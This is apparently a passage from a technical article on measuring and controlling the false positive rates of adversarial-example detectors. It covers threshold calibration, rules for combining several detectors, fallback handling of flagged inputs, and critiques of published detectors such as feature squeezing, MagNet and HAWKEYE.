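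Real detectors also have this problem. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies a related task, detecting inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. It calls AUROC an average criterion and also reports detection rates at a 1% FPR, which were very low for most of the older methods it tested, often close to zero. Many attacks had scores too close to those of safe inputs to be detected at such a strict threshold.

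*NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects adversarial examples from records of a network's internal computation, reports the detection rate at a 1% FPR and the FPR at 95% detection alongside AUROC. It warns that the detection rate at a 1% FPR can be unstable at extreme settings in a few of its malware tests, where the scores separate almost perfectly. Small samples can also make detection rates at low FPRs unstable. With 100 clean inputs, a 1% FPR allows only one false positive, so a single unusual input can determine the detection rate.

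The most useful report for an operator gives the FPR, detection rate and system accuracy at the same stated threshold. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) does this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.49% clean accuracy. At a 5% FPR, system accuracy on clean images was 88.70%, a loss of 3.79 percentage points. Raising the FPR increased detection but lowered system accuracy further, a trade-off that a single AUROC figure doesn't show.

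### Detectors compared side by side

In the broadest older comparison, Aldahdooh and colleagues retested eight detectors on four datasets in 2021. Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of the four, has 200 classes of small photographs. They trained three of the detectors (KD+BU, LID and NSS) on both adversarial examples and clean images, and the other five on clean images alone. The table gives FPRs averaged over attacks that used full knowledge of the classifier.

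| Detector | Preset target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | none | 2.3% | 3.9% | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| LID | none | 1.2% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| NSS | none | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 21.9% |
| Feature squeezing | 5% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| MagNet | 1% on MNIST, 5% elsewhere | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DNR | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | not tested |
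| SFAD | 10% | 10.8% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| NIC | about 10% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

Much of this table reflects the researchers' choices. Feature squeezing's FPR is near 5% and DNR's is near 10% because those were the targets. For NIC, the researchers set a parameter that limits the share of normal training data outside its boundary to about 10%. The measured rate can also differ from the target. MagNet flagged far fewer clean images than its target allowed, while SFAD flagged 16.4% of the Tiny ImageNet images when its target was 10%.

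Because the FPRs differ, the detection rates aren't directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, NIC detected 79% of the attacks on average and feature squeezing 44%, but NIC also flagged twice as many clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, MagNet had a low FPR but detected only 1.2% of the attacks on average, hardly better than flagging about 1% of all images at random.

Newer comparisons often report measures that don't give the FPR directly. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its method with several others on ImageNet under six attacks, and reports that its accuracy and AUROC are typically 0.98 to 0.99. If half the inputs are clean, a detection accuracy of 98% means that the FPR and the share of missed attacks add up to 4%, so the FPR could be anything from 0 to 4%. The paper also gives precision and recall, so a reader who knows the proportion of clean images can calculate the FPR. *Detecting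 Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) splits its data into non-overlapping sets for training (70%), validation (15%) and testing (15%), but its main results, for three datasets and five kinds of attack, are AUROC values.

The SAEgis experiments offer a better 2026 comparison because every method had the same 2% target and the false positives can be calculated from the published precision and recall. "Dense" is a simpler method that compares a model's internal values with averages for clean and adversarial images. PIP is an earlier detector that uses the model's attention patterns. The figures show the average number of clean images flagged per 100, with the lowest and highest counts in brackets.

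| Method | Calibrated and tested on the same dataset | Calibrated on one dataset, tested on another |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one layer | 1.6 (0–3) | 59 (0–100) |
| Dense, several layers | 2.4 (0–7) | 47 (4–96) |
| PIP | 2.0 (2–2) | 2.0 (2–2) |
| SAEgis, one layer | 1.7 (1–3) | 7.5 (0–41) |
| SAEgis, three layers | 2.2 (0–5) | 7.8 (1–22) |

All five methods averaged close to the 2% target false positive rate when the calibration and test images came from the same dataset. The 2% setting did little to limit false positives when the datasets differed. After calibration on medical images, the one-layer dense method flagged every clean everyday picture in two of its tests. It also flagged every attack in those tests, so it did not distinguish attacks from clean images. SAEgis did much better but still flagged 22 of 100 clean images in its worst three-layer result, far too many to attribute to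 chance.

### Errors that make the rate look better than it is

**Choosing the threshold on the test data.** If a researcher sets the threshold so that 2 of 100 clean test images exceed it, the measured FPR will be 2% regardless of the rate on new images. Aldahdooh and colleagues calculated the thresholds for DNR and SFAD from clean test images, so DNR's close agreement with its 10% target is weak evidence about its FPR on new images. In the SAEgis experiments, PIP flagged exactly two clean images in every test, which is more regular than one would expect if the threshold came from a separate sample. Setting the threshold on the test images would produce this pattern, but one can't tell from the published figures whether that happened.

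A subtler version is to try many thresholds and report the best result. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* when they compared detectors of hidden triggers. For each detector that outputs a score, they chose the accept-or-reject threshold with the highest combined rating for stopping attacks and keeping clean accuracy. They count refusals as errors, and this method treats all score-based detectors alike. But an operator can't choose a threshold by looking at attacks that haven't happened yet. For deployment, Keenan and colleagues suggest using trusted data to set the threshold for a desired FPR, such as 5%.

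Other settings can leak information in the same way. The SAEgis researchers chose their layers and number of features in preliminary experiments with a pair of datasets and an attack that also appear in the main results. The scores for that combination may therefore somewhat overstate the detector's performance.

Testers often use attack data to set the threshold, choosing the value that gives the highest accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. For the bell-curve detector above, that threshold lies halfway between the average clean and adversarial scores and flags 12% of clean inputs. If the tester uses a weaker attack, with average scores only one standard deviation above those of clean inputs, the best threshold is lower and flags 31% of clean inputs. Changing the attack has therefore more than doubled the FPR on the same clean data.

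LID's FPR similarly depends on the attack used to train it. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a separate LID detector for each attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on one weak attack flagged no clean images and no adversarial ones. The detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack flagged 24.7% of clean images and 48% of adversarial ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the FPR ranged from 0 to 34%, so the average of 8.1% describes none of these detectors well.

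**Leaving out clean images that the classifier gets wrong.** Researchers sometimes drop these images because it makes little sense to attack a picture that the classifier already mislabels. But a deployed system receives them too, and detectors often flag them at a higher rate. The FPR over all clean inputs is

F = A × (FPR on correctly classified inputs) + (1 − A) × (FPR on misclassified inputs)

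where A is clean accuracy. The figures in *A Few Large Shifts* allow both parts to be worked out if its FPR was exactly 5%. The detector flagged about 4.1% of the images that the classifier had right and 16% of those it had wrong. Without the misclassified images, its reported rate would have been 4.1%. The gap is wider for less accurate classifiers, as in the CIFAR-10 system of Chen and colleagues, where including the misclassified images nearly doubled the rate.

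## Combining several detectors without adding false positives

Different detectors catch different attacks, so an operator may want to run several at once. The system then needs a rule for combining their flags or scores into one decision. Depending on the rule and how often the detectors flag the same clean images, adding detectors can multiply the false positive rate or cut it to a fraction. System accuracy still equals A − B, but B now counts the correctly classified clean inputs that the combination flags.

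### The any rule

Under the any rule, the system flags an input if at least one detector flags it. Suppose k detectors have false positive rates f₁ to f_k and make their mistakes independently, so that a flag from one on a clean image tells you nothing about the others. The combined rate is then

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_k)

If an input is rejected whenever any detector flags it, five independent detectors with a 1% false positive rate each have a combined rate of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and ten have a combined rate of 9.6%. The same formula gives the combined detection rate, so two independent detectors that each catch 95% of attacks together catch 99.75%.

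Real detectors are rarely independent, but the individual rates still set limits:

largest fᵢ ≤ F ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k

For the five detectors, F ranges from 1%, if they all flag the same images, to 5%, if no two flag the same one. If the detectors are independent, F is close to 5%, because two detectors that each flag 1% of images seldom flag the same one by chance.

An operator can use the upper limit to divide a total acceptable false-positive rate safely among detectors. If the total is 2% and there are four detectors, each can be allowed 0.5%, and the combined rate can't exceed 2% however their mistakes overlap. Assuming independence would raise each share only to 0.504%, so there is little reason to rely on that assumption. The shares can also be unequal, such as 1.4% for one detector and 0.2% for each of the other three, which makes sense if the first catches many more adversarial examples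 for each extra false positive.

Splitting the false-positive budget among detectors gives each one a lower target, which requires more calibration data. A conformal threshold needs at least 49 clean images for a 2% target, but at least 199 for a 0.5% target. Splitting also leaves part of the budget unused when the detectors tend to flag the same clean images, because the combined false-positive rate then falls well below the sum of the individual rates.

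Calibrating the combination as if it were a single detector avoids this waste:

1. Use one set of clean images to convert each detector's score into a p-value, which puts all the detectors on the same scale.
2. For each new image, take the lowest of its p-values as the combined score, with low values the suspicious ones.
3. Set the threshold for this combined score on a second set of clean images.

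The overlap between the detectors no longer matters, because the second set reflects it. The same procedure works for the "all" rule using the highest p-value, and for a two-out-of-three vote using the middle one.

### Feature squeezing as an any rule

Feature squeezing follows the any rule, because it flags an image when the highest of its scores is above the threshold.

Xu and colleagues set that threshold on clean images alone. They rejected the common practice of choosing the threshold with the best training accuracy because most real inputs are benign and a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks. They split their images at random into two halves. For each clean image in the first half, they took the highest score across all the squeezers, then chose a threshold that no more than 5% of these scores exceeded. The 5% limit therefore covered all the squeezers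 together and did not have to be divided among them. The results below come from the second half.

| Test set | Detection, best single squeezer | Detection, joint system | FPR, joint system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.3% | 98.2% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.6% | 84.5% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 81.6% | 85.9% | 8.33% |

The "any" rule worked best on MNIST. Reducing the digits to black and white caught almost every successful attack that spread small changes over the whole image, but it missed many that changed a few pixels drastically, which median smoothing was better at catching. Together, the two methods caught 98.2% of the successful attacks, and the false positive rate stayed under the target.

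On CIFAR-10, the two extra squeezers added less than one percentage point of detection, apparently because their scores are on a smaller scale than those of median smoothing. At a 5% false-positive target, median smoothing alone needed a threshold of 1.1296, while reduced colour depth needed only 0.3301 and the second kind of smoothing 0.2910. The joint threshold was 1.1402, so a colour-depth score of 0.5 has no effect in the joint system, even though it would be unusually high for a clean image. Converting the scores to p-values first would give all three squeezers an equal chance to raise a flag, but some of the allowed false positives would then come from weaker squeezers.

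The ImageNet rate of 8.33% is well above the target. Each half held only about 450 clean images, but chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one split in 40. Selecting the best of many configurations may also have contributed. If several configurations are about equally good, the one with the highest detection rate probably has a threshold that came out low by chance, and a low threshold also flags more clean images.

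### The all rule

Under the all rule, the system flags an input only if every detector flags it. If the mistakes are independent, the rates multiply:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k

Two detectors at 5% each would flag only 0.25% of clean inputs. Detection rates multiply too, so two detectors that each catch 95% of attacks catch about 90% together. Without independence, the limits are

f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k − (k − 1) ≤ F ≤ smallest fᵢ

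with zero as the lower limit when the left-hand side is negative. For the two detectors above, the combined FPR could be anything from 0 to 5%, while the combined detection rate must lie between 90% and 95%. This is awkward for an operator, who can predict the loss of detection fairly well but can't predict the reduction in false positives without measuring it.

In *Hawkeye*, Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019) objected that feature squeezing rejects too many ordinary images, and they proposed a detector that works with the all rule. Like feature squeezing, it runs the classifier on the original image and on a simplified copy. The copy has fewer brightness levels because the detector rounds each pixel value down to a multiple of a chosen step size. A step of 128, for example, leaves only the values 0 and 128. Feature squeezing then reduces the difference between the two outputs to a single distance,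 whereas Hawkeye passes the difference for each class to a small neural network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The network outputs a number from 0 to 1, and the detector flags the image if that number is above 0.5.

Two such detectors with different step sizes form a cascade, which flags an image only if both do. A later version, *HAWKEYE*, tested this on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Using the cascade instead of one detector reduced the share of clean images flagged from about 1% to 0.4% on FashionMNIST, 11% to 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7% to 2.1% on ImageNet.

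### Shared mistakes

The cascade reduces false positives, but by much less than it would if the detectors made independent mistakes. If they did, and both had the single detector's false-positive rate, the cascade would flag 0.01%, 1.2% and 0.5% of clean images. The measured rates are about 40, 6 and 4 times as high.

This gap arises partly because the second detector was often worse than the first. The supplement to *HAWKEYE* gives a separate rate for each component. The table uses the components trained on the single-step attack that changes each colour value by 4 out of 255. The first two rows come from Koo and colleagues.

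| Test set | First detector | Second detector | Both, if independent | Both, measured | Correlation of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2019) | 3.8% | 5.1% | 0.19% | 0.2% | about 0 |
| ImageNet (2019) | 18.2% | 19.5% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 0.34 |
| FashionMNIST | 1.4% | 3.1% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.4% | 30.3% | 3.5% | 7.3% | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | 7.0% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.25 |

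On CIFAR-10, the second detector flagged 30.3% of clean images, almost three times as many as the first. Using the detectors' true false-positive rates, the cascade's FPR is about twice what it would be if their mistakes were independent, instead of six times. It is still about nine times as high on FashionMNIST and more than four times as high on the later ImageNet test. The mistakes look independent only on the MNIST digits.

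The last column follows from the other rates. For two detectors,

share flagged by both = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their flags on clean images. It is 0 if the flags are independent and 1 if they are identical. Values around 0.2 sound harmless, but they matter a great deal when false positives are rare. With two detectors at 1% and ρ = 0.2, both flag 0.21% of clean images, about 20 times the independent figure of 0.01%. When the two rates are equal, the second detector can never cut the FPR to less than ρ times the original rate. A correlation of 0.2 therefore limits the improvement to a factor of five.

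*HAWKEYE* also checks for shared mistakes by dividing the number of clean images that both detectors flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The ratio was low for detectors with different step sizes, so the paper concludes that their errors are relatively independent. But a low ratio doesn't establish this, because detectors that seldom raise false alarms can have a low ratio even when their errors are related. The rates in the table give a ratio of about 10% on FashionMNIST, where independent errors would give 1%, and 18% on the later ImageNet test, where they would give less than 4%.

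The two detectors' false positives should overlap somewhat, because both detectors run the same classifier on the same image and react when its outputs change. If a clean image is close to the border between two classes, the outputs are likely to change at either step size. Detectors that use different kinds of evidence may overlap less, but the only way to know is to run them on the same clean images and count the false positives they share.

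To show by counting that a cascade flags at most 0.01% of clean images, one needs about 30,000 independent clean images without a single flag, which is three times the size of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set. Multiplying two measured rates would take fewer images, but on FashionMNIST it would have given a false-positive rate nine times too low.

### What the cascade costs in detection

The all-rule limits also show how much detection the HAWKEYE cascade lost when applied to the detection rates of the same components, as in the next table. The last column is a rough estimate of what the better single detector would catch if the operator raised its threshold until its FPR matched the cascade's. The estimate assumes that clean and adversarial scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

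| Test set | Better single detector | Cascade, limits | Single detector at the cascade's FPR, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 99.5% | 98.3% to 98.8% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 79.9% to 83.8% | 93% to 94% |
| ImageNet | 95.2% | 88.8% to 93.6% | 87% |

On CIFAR-10, the cascade must lose at least 12 percentage points of detection, because the second detector caught only 83.8% of attacks. The cascade lowers the FPR from 11.4% to 7.3%, which raises worst-case system accuracy from 76.0% to 80.1% for a classifier with 87.44% clean accuracy. Raising the first detector's threshold would probably have lowered the FPR as much while losing far less detection. On ImageNet, where the two detectors were about equally good, the cascade appears to be the better choice.

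The loss is larger for attacks that make smaller changes. In the 2019 ImageNet tests, the two detectors caught 72.2% and 67.4% of attacks that changed each colour value by two steps out of 255, so the cascade could catch at most 67.4%. Koo and colleagues found that about 40% of the altered images passed the cascade and misled the classifier, even though they counted the classifier as misled only if the correct label was missing from its top five. They called this rate unacceptably high and suggested pairing the cascade with a classifier trained to resist small changes.

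*HAWKEYE* also compares its cascade with feature squeezing under the any rule, which flagged more than 49% of clean CIFAR-10 images in its tests. Xu and colleagues' system flagged 4.93%. The figures differ so much because *HAWKEYE* used its own version of feature squeezing, which kept only the reduction in brightness levels and compared the classifier's raw outputs instead of its probabilities. The two components of this version flagged 21.3% and 44.1% of clean images in one test, and the any rule always flags at least as many clean images as its worst component does. The 49% is therefore a fair warning about joining detectors that already have high false positive rates, but it is weak evidence about an any rule with a jointly set threshold.

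*HAWKEYE* switches from the all rule to the any rule when individual detectors catch less than about 75% of attacks. It also suggests the any rule when attackers may know the detectors, because an attacker needs to fool only one detector to get past the all rule.

### Majority vote

A majority vote flags an input if more than half of the detectors do. For three detectors with the same rate f and independent mistakes, the combined rate is

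F = 3f² − 2f³

At 5% each, this gives 0.7%. More generally, if the system requires m flags from k such detectors,

F = Σ C(k, j) fʲ (1 − f)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors out of k. Setting m to 1 gives the any rule, and setting it to k gives the all rule.

Without independence, F can't exceed the sum of the individual rates divided by m, because every flagged input uses up at least m individual flags. Three detectors at 5% could therefore produce a vote with an FPR of 7.5%, higher than that of any member. For this to happen, the false positives would have to fall in pairs: one 2.5% of clean images fools the first and second detectors, another 2.5% the second and third, and another 2.5% the first and third. Such a neat arrangement is unlikely, but it shows that voting alone doesn't guarantee a lower FPR. At the other end, F is at least

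(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k − (m − 1)) / (k − m + 1)

or zero if that is negative. This lower limit is more useful for detection rates.

The next table compares the rules for three detectors that each have an FPR of 5% and a detection rate of 95%. The column on shared mistakes assumes that 1% of clean images are odd enough to fool all three detectors and that the detectors' other mistakes are independent.

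| Rule | FPR, independent | FPR, 1% shared mistakes | FPR, limits | Detection, independent | Detection, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 14.3% | 12.5% | 5% to 15% | 99.99% | 95% to 100% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0% to 7.5% | 99.3% | 92.5% to 100% |
| All | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0% to 5% | 85.7% | 85% to 95% |

Shared mistakes raise the all rule's FPR about eighty-fold and double the vote's. The all rule then loses most of its advantage over the vote but still has a lower detection rate. With three reasonably good detectors that share some mistakes, a vote is often the better compromise. The detectors vote on whether to flag an input, unlike a group of classifiers that vote on its label.

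MindArmour, a security library for Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore, offers all three rules. According to MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors*, its ensemble detector takes a list of detectors and a policy of "vote", "all" or "any". The default is "vote", which in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors.ensemble_detector* (2019) requires more than half of the detectors to agree. With two detectors, as in the documentation's example, this is the same as the all rule. An operator who adds a second detector to catch more attacks will therefore catch fewer unless they change the policy.

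The component detectors also come with different default false positive rates. The default is 1% for a detector based on reconstruction error and 5% for one based on smoothing. If both hit their targets, the policies give the following results:

- With "any", the combined FPR is between 5% and 6%, or 5.95% if the mistakes are independent.
- With "all" or "vote", it is between 0 and 1%, or 0.05% if the mistakes are independent.

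The ensemble class can't set a joint threshold, because its fitting function only returns an error. The operator has to fit each detector separately and then measure the combined false positive rate on fresh clean images.

That measurement may also reveal a software fault. The documentation describes each detector's output as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every flagged image. The published code for the ensemble appears to use these values as image positions when it counts the flags. If so, it would add votes to the first two images in a batch, regardless of which images the detectors had flagged. Testing a batch of ten images in which only the seventh is known to be flagged would show whether an installed version has this problem.

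### One score learned from all detectors

The any rule, the all rule and the vote all discard information, because they treat a score just above the threshold like one far above it. A learned combination keeps the scores and gives each one a weight. Logistic regression is a common choice. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k)))

where s₁ to s_k are the detectors' scores, and learns the weights w and the constant b from examples of clean and adversarial inputs. The system flags an input if p is above a threshold.

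When a learned rule combines several detectors, their individual FPRs don't give useful limits on the combined FPR. The rule can flag an image that every detector scores as only slightly suspicious, and it can pass one that a single detector would have flagged. The operator controls the FPR by treating the rule's output p as a single detector's score and setting the threshold on fresh clean images. The conformal guarantee then applies to p as it does to any other score.

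An invented example shows when this is worth the effort. It combines two detectors with independent scores, each a copy of the bell-curve detector that catches 50% of attacks at a 1% FPR. Every combination in the table has a total FPR of 1%.

| Rule | Detection when the attack raises both scores | Detection when the attack raises only one |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 64% | 40% |
| All | 73% | 9% |
| Sum of the two scores | 83% | 25% |

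Logistic regression would learn the sum rule from attacks that raise both scores equally. The sum is clearly the best rule against those attacks, but the "any" rule is best when each attack affects only one detector, as with the different squeezers on MNIST. The "all" rule does poorly in that case because the unaffected detector nearly always misses the attack. Correlation between the scores also reduces the benefit of the sum. With a correlation of 0.5, detection in the first column falls from 83% to 64%, and with identical scores it is 50%, the same as for a single detector. None of these figures apply to an attacker who designs inputs to fool both detectors at once. Combining weak detectors adds little security against such an attacker.

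In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2023) built ENAD from three detectors that examine a classifier's hidden layers. The first, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around normal data. The second uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the typical members of its class, allowing for their usual spread. The third, LID, estimates how an image's nearest neighbours are arranged around it. Each detector scores every layer separately, and logistic regression combines all the scores.

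In the preprint *Unity is strength* (2021), Craighero and colleagues tested ENAD with two kinds of network, three image datasets and four attacks. They found that its components' predictions overlapped very little and that each component's performance depended on the layer and the attack. Combining detectors can help most under these conditions, and ENAD beat its competitors in the large majority of settings. The results are reported as AUROC and AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), neither of which gives ENAD's FPR at a particular threshold.

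The researchers' dataset would also make an FPR hard to interpret. They started with test images that the classifier labelled correctly, then added an equal number of copies with random noise and an equal number of adversarial examples. They counted the noisy copies as benign, and the classifier had to label those correctly too. An FPR from this data would leave out misclassified clean images and mix ordinary pictures with noisy ones.

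The training mixture also affects the meaning of p. One third of the images in this dataset were adversarial, while a deployed service might see one attack in 10,000 inputs, or none for months. A p above 0.5 means that an image is more likely adversarial than benign in the training mixture, but the same p may correspond to a much lower probability of an attack in service. The threshold therefore has to be set using clean calibration images.

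SAEgis, the 2026 detector for vision-language models, combines scores more simply, by averaging them over three layers. Using three layers instead of one did not lower the average FPR, but it roughly halved the highest FPR on datasets other than the calibration dataset.

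## Systems that answer flagged inputs or classify by vote

When a system passes flagged inputs to a person, a second model or a program that repairs images, some of the clean inputs it flagged still get the right label. Other systems have no separate detector and treat disagreement between several models as a sign of attack.

### Counting the fallback's answers

Let G be the fallback's accuracy on the clean inputs that the detector flags. Then

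total accuracy = (A − B) + F × G

The bracket is the system's accuracy when it refuses flagged inputs, and F × G is the share of all clean inputs that the fallback labels correctly. Suppose a classifier has 95% clean accuracy and the detector flags 5% of clean inputs, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. Out of 10,000 clean images, the system flags 500 and correctly labels 9,025 (90.25%) without the fallback. A fallback that is 80% accurate on the flagged images labels another 400 correctly, which raises the system's accuracy to 94.25%.

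The classifier alone would have labelled 475 of the 500 correctly, so the system still gives 75 fewer correct answers. Total accuracy reaches A only if G is at least B/F, the classifier's accuracy on the flagged inputs. A fallback that returned the classifier's label would meet this condition exactly, but it would stop no attacks. A claim that a system preserves total accuracy therefore means little without a result for adversarial inputs.

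G has to be measured on flagged inputs, because they may be harder than average. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the classifier was right on about 76% of the clean images that the detector flagged. For the neighbourhood-search system of Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 figure was about 45%. Both are far below the classifiers' overall clean accuracy. A second model may well be less accurate on the same images too. If it is 95% accurate on ordinary images but 60% accurate on flagged ones, it adds 3 percentage points in the example above, whereas using the 95% figure for G would give 4.75.

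A system can also gain accuracy by passing hard images to a fallback. The classifier in Chen, Raghuram and colleagues' system was 84.84% accurate on its own, but it did so badly on the images the system refused that a fallback with 80% accuracy on those images would raise total accuracy to about 88%.

Measuring G takes little extra work, since the tester only has to run the fallback on the clean test images that the detector flagged and count the correct answers. If the fallback classifies 80% of 500 flagged images correctly, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Since the fallback handles only 5% of the inputs, this error adds less than 0.2 points of uncertainty to total accuracy.

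### MagNet repairs what it accepts

*Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes MagNet, which combines detectors with a repair network. Both use autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) trained only on clean images. An autoencoder reproduces familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so one kind of detector flags an image when the reproduction differs too much from the original. A second kind works much like feature squeezing, but uses the reproduction instead of the simplified copy.

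MagNet rejects the images it flags. Every other image goes through the repair network, another autoencoder, and the classifier labels the result. Large alterations are easier to detect but harder to repair. Small ones barely affect the reproduction error, so they tend to get past the detectors, but the repair network can often undo them. The repair network therefore has to work on accepted images, which include nearly all clean images.

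Meng and Chen counted a clean image as correct only if the system accepted it and gave it the right label, so their figures are system accuracy. The defence lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. They called the MNIST loss negligible and the CIFAR-10 loss small, but the share of clean CIFAR-10 images without a correct answer rose from 9.4% to 13.2%, an increase of about 40%.

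False positives explain only part of the CIFAR-10 loss. Meng and Chen used three detectors and set their thresholds on clean validation images, allowing a false positive rate of 0.5% for one and 1% for each of the other two. Even if one detector's flag was enough for refusal, the three could refuse at most 2.5% of those images. If the rates were similar on the test set, at least 1.3 of the 3.8 lost points came from clean images that the system accepted but mislabelled after repair.

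A separate experiment supports this estimate. Meng and Chen trained eight other repair networks and measured the classifier's accuracy on repaired clean images without detectors. Accuracy was between 88.7% and 89.3%, a loss of 1.3 to 1.9 points. The comparison isn't exact because they trained these eight networks to differ from one another, but it suggests that MagNet would lose some clean accuracy even with a false positive rate of zero.

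### Denoising only flagged images

ReabsNet avoids this loss by repairing only images that look unnatural. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *One Stone, Two Birds*) applied the same idea to a detector that examines images in batches. A batch that passes goes straight to the classifier, and a flagged batch first goes through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the adversarial alteration.

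The detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far two groups of images differ as groups. Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

If both groups come from the same source, images resemble the other group as much as their own, and the result is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues based the similarity measure partly on features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, then tuned it on clean and adversarial images to maximize the difference between the groups relative to its random variation.

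Zhang and colleagues also used MMD to train the denoiser. It received adversarial images with random noise added and learned to produce images that a fixed classifier labelled correctly and whose distribution resembled that of clean images. They tried to reduce the distance between the adversarial and clean distributions because they had proved, in a simplified two-class setting, that the error rate on adversarial images is at most the error rate on clean images plus a measure of that distance. The bound does not limit the damage a denoiser can do to a clean image.

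Zhang and colleagues write that separating the two kinds of input keeps accuracy on clean images "nearly unaffected". That is plausible when few clean images reach the denoiser, but detecting in batches makes this harder to ensure. Suppose a service uses batches of 100, and 1% of its inputs are adversarial and arrive at random. About 63% of clean images then share a batch with at least one adversarial example. A detector that flagged every such batch would send most clean images to the denoiser, even if it never flagged an entirely clean batch. The detector may also miss a single adversarial image among 100, and then the whole batch, including the attack, bypasses the denoiser.

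For a batch detector, F depends on the amount of adversarial traffic and how it is spread. G is the classifier's accuracy on denoised clean images, and it needs to be measured separately because the denoiser was trained on adversarial images.

Zhang and colleagues also say that their method improves clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they compare it with other defences. Many of those defences lower clean accuracy, so a system can beat them and still be less accurate on clean inputs than the undefended classifier.

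### A second answer from the middle layers

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, built a fallback from the classifier's middle layers. They computed a centre for each class at each layer by averaging the features of the training images. The detector compares a new image with these centres at several layers and combines the similarities into one score per class. A clean image should stay close to the centres of its own class across layers, while an adversarial example starts near one class and drifts towards another. The system therefore flags an image if its highest class score is below a threshold.

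Unflagged images get the classifier's usual label. For a flagged image, layers 2, 3 and 4 each vote for the class with the nearest centre. The reasoning is that an attack disrupts the later layers most, so the earlier ones may still indicate the right class.

Sun and colleagues tested two networks on CIFAR-10, with alterations of up to 8/255.

| Method | ResNet-20, clean | ResNet-20, adversarial | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, adversarial |
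|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.03% | 4.91% | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| Adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% | 78.48% | 50.74% |
| Detector and layer vote | 82.77% | 44.17% | 80.01% | 46.1% |

Compared with standard training, the new system loses 9.3 points of clean accuracy on ResNet-20 and 12.2 on ResNet-18. On ResNet-20, the share of clean images labeled wrongly rises from 8% to 17%. The system has more clean accuracy than adversarial training, which retrains the network on adversarial examples, by 5.1 points on ResNet-20 and 1.5 on ResNet-18, though it labels fewer adversarial images correctly in both cases. The paper presents its ResNet-20 comparison as a demonstration of high robustness "without compromising clean accuracy", but only the comparison with adversarial training supports that wording.

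The classifier did not cause this loss. It is an ordinary trained network, and it still labels everything that the detector passes. If it is the same network as the one in the "standard training" row, all of the loss comes from clean images that the detector flagged and the vote then mislabelled. In symbols,

loss = F × (classifier's accuracy on flagged clean images − G)

Sun and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, but this equation gives a minimum for it. The difference in brackets can't be more than 1, so the detector must have flagged at least 9.3% of clean images on ResNet-20 and 12.2% on ResNet-18. The true rates are probably much higher, because they would equal these minimums only if the classifier would have labelled every flagged image correctly and the vote got every one wrong. If the classifier would have been right on 92% of the flagged images and the vote was right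 on half, the rate for ResNet-20 would be about 22%.

Two design choices help explain the loss. Sun and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the scores of clean and adversarial images, apparently on the test images, and set no limit on false positives. They also picked the voting layers for their accuracy on adversarial images. The vote leaves out the final layers, where clean images lie closest to their class centres, although those layers would help classify clean images flagged by mistake.

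The ResNet-20 results also show that answering flagged inputs can produce wrong labels under attack. The detector caught 80.28% of adversarial images, and a system that refused those images would have mislabeled none of them. With the layer vote answering instead, only 44.17% of adversarial images received the correct label. Refusal would have lowered accuracy on clean images, so the better choice depends on whether a wrong label or a missing one does more harm.

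### When disagreement is the detector

If a system answers only when two models agree, its system accuracy is the share of clean inputs that both label correctly. It can't exceed the weaker model's accuracy. Two models with 95% accuracy each give a system accuracy between 90% and 95%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Votes among more than two models can be less strict, as can the rules for combining detectors.

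When a design trains new models or alters the existing one, the baseline for its clean accuracy is an ordinary network trained for the same task.

### Five networks trained to disagree

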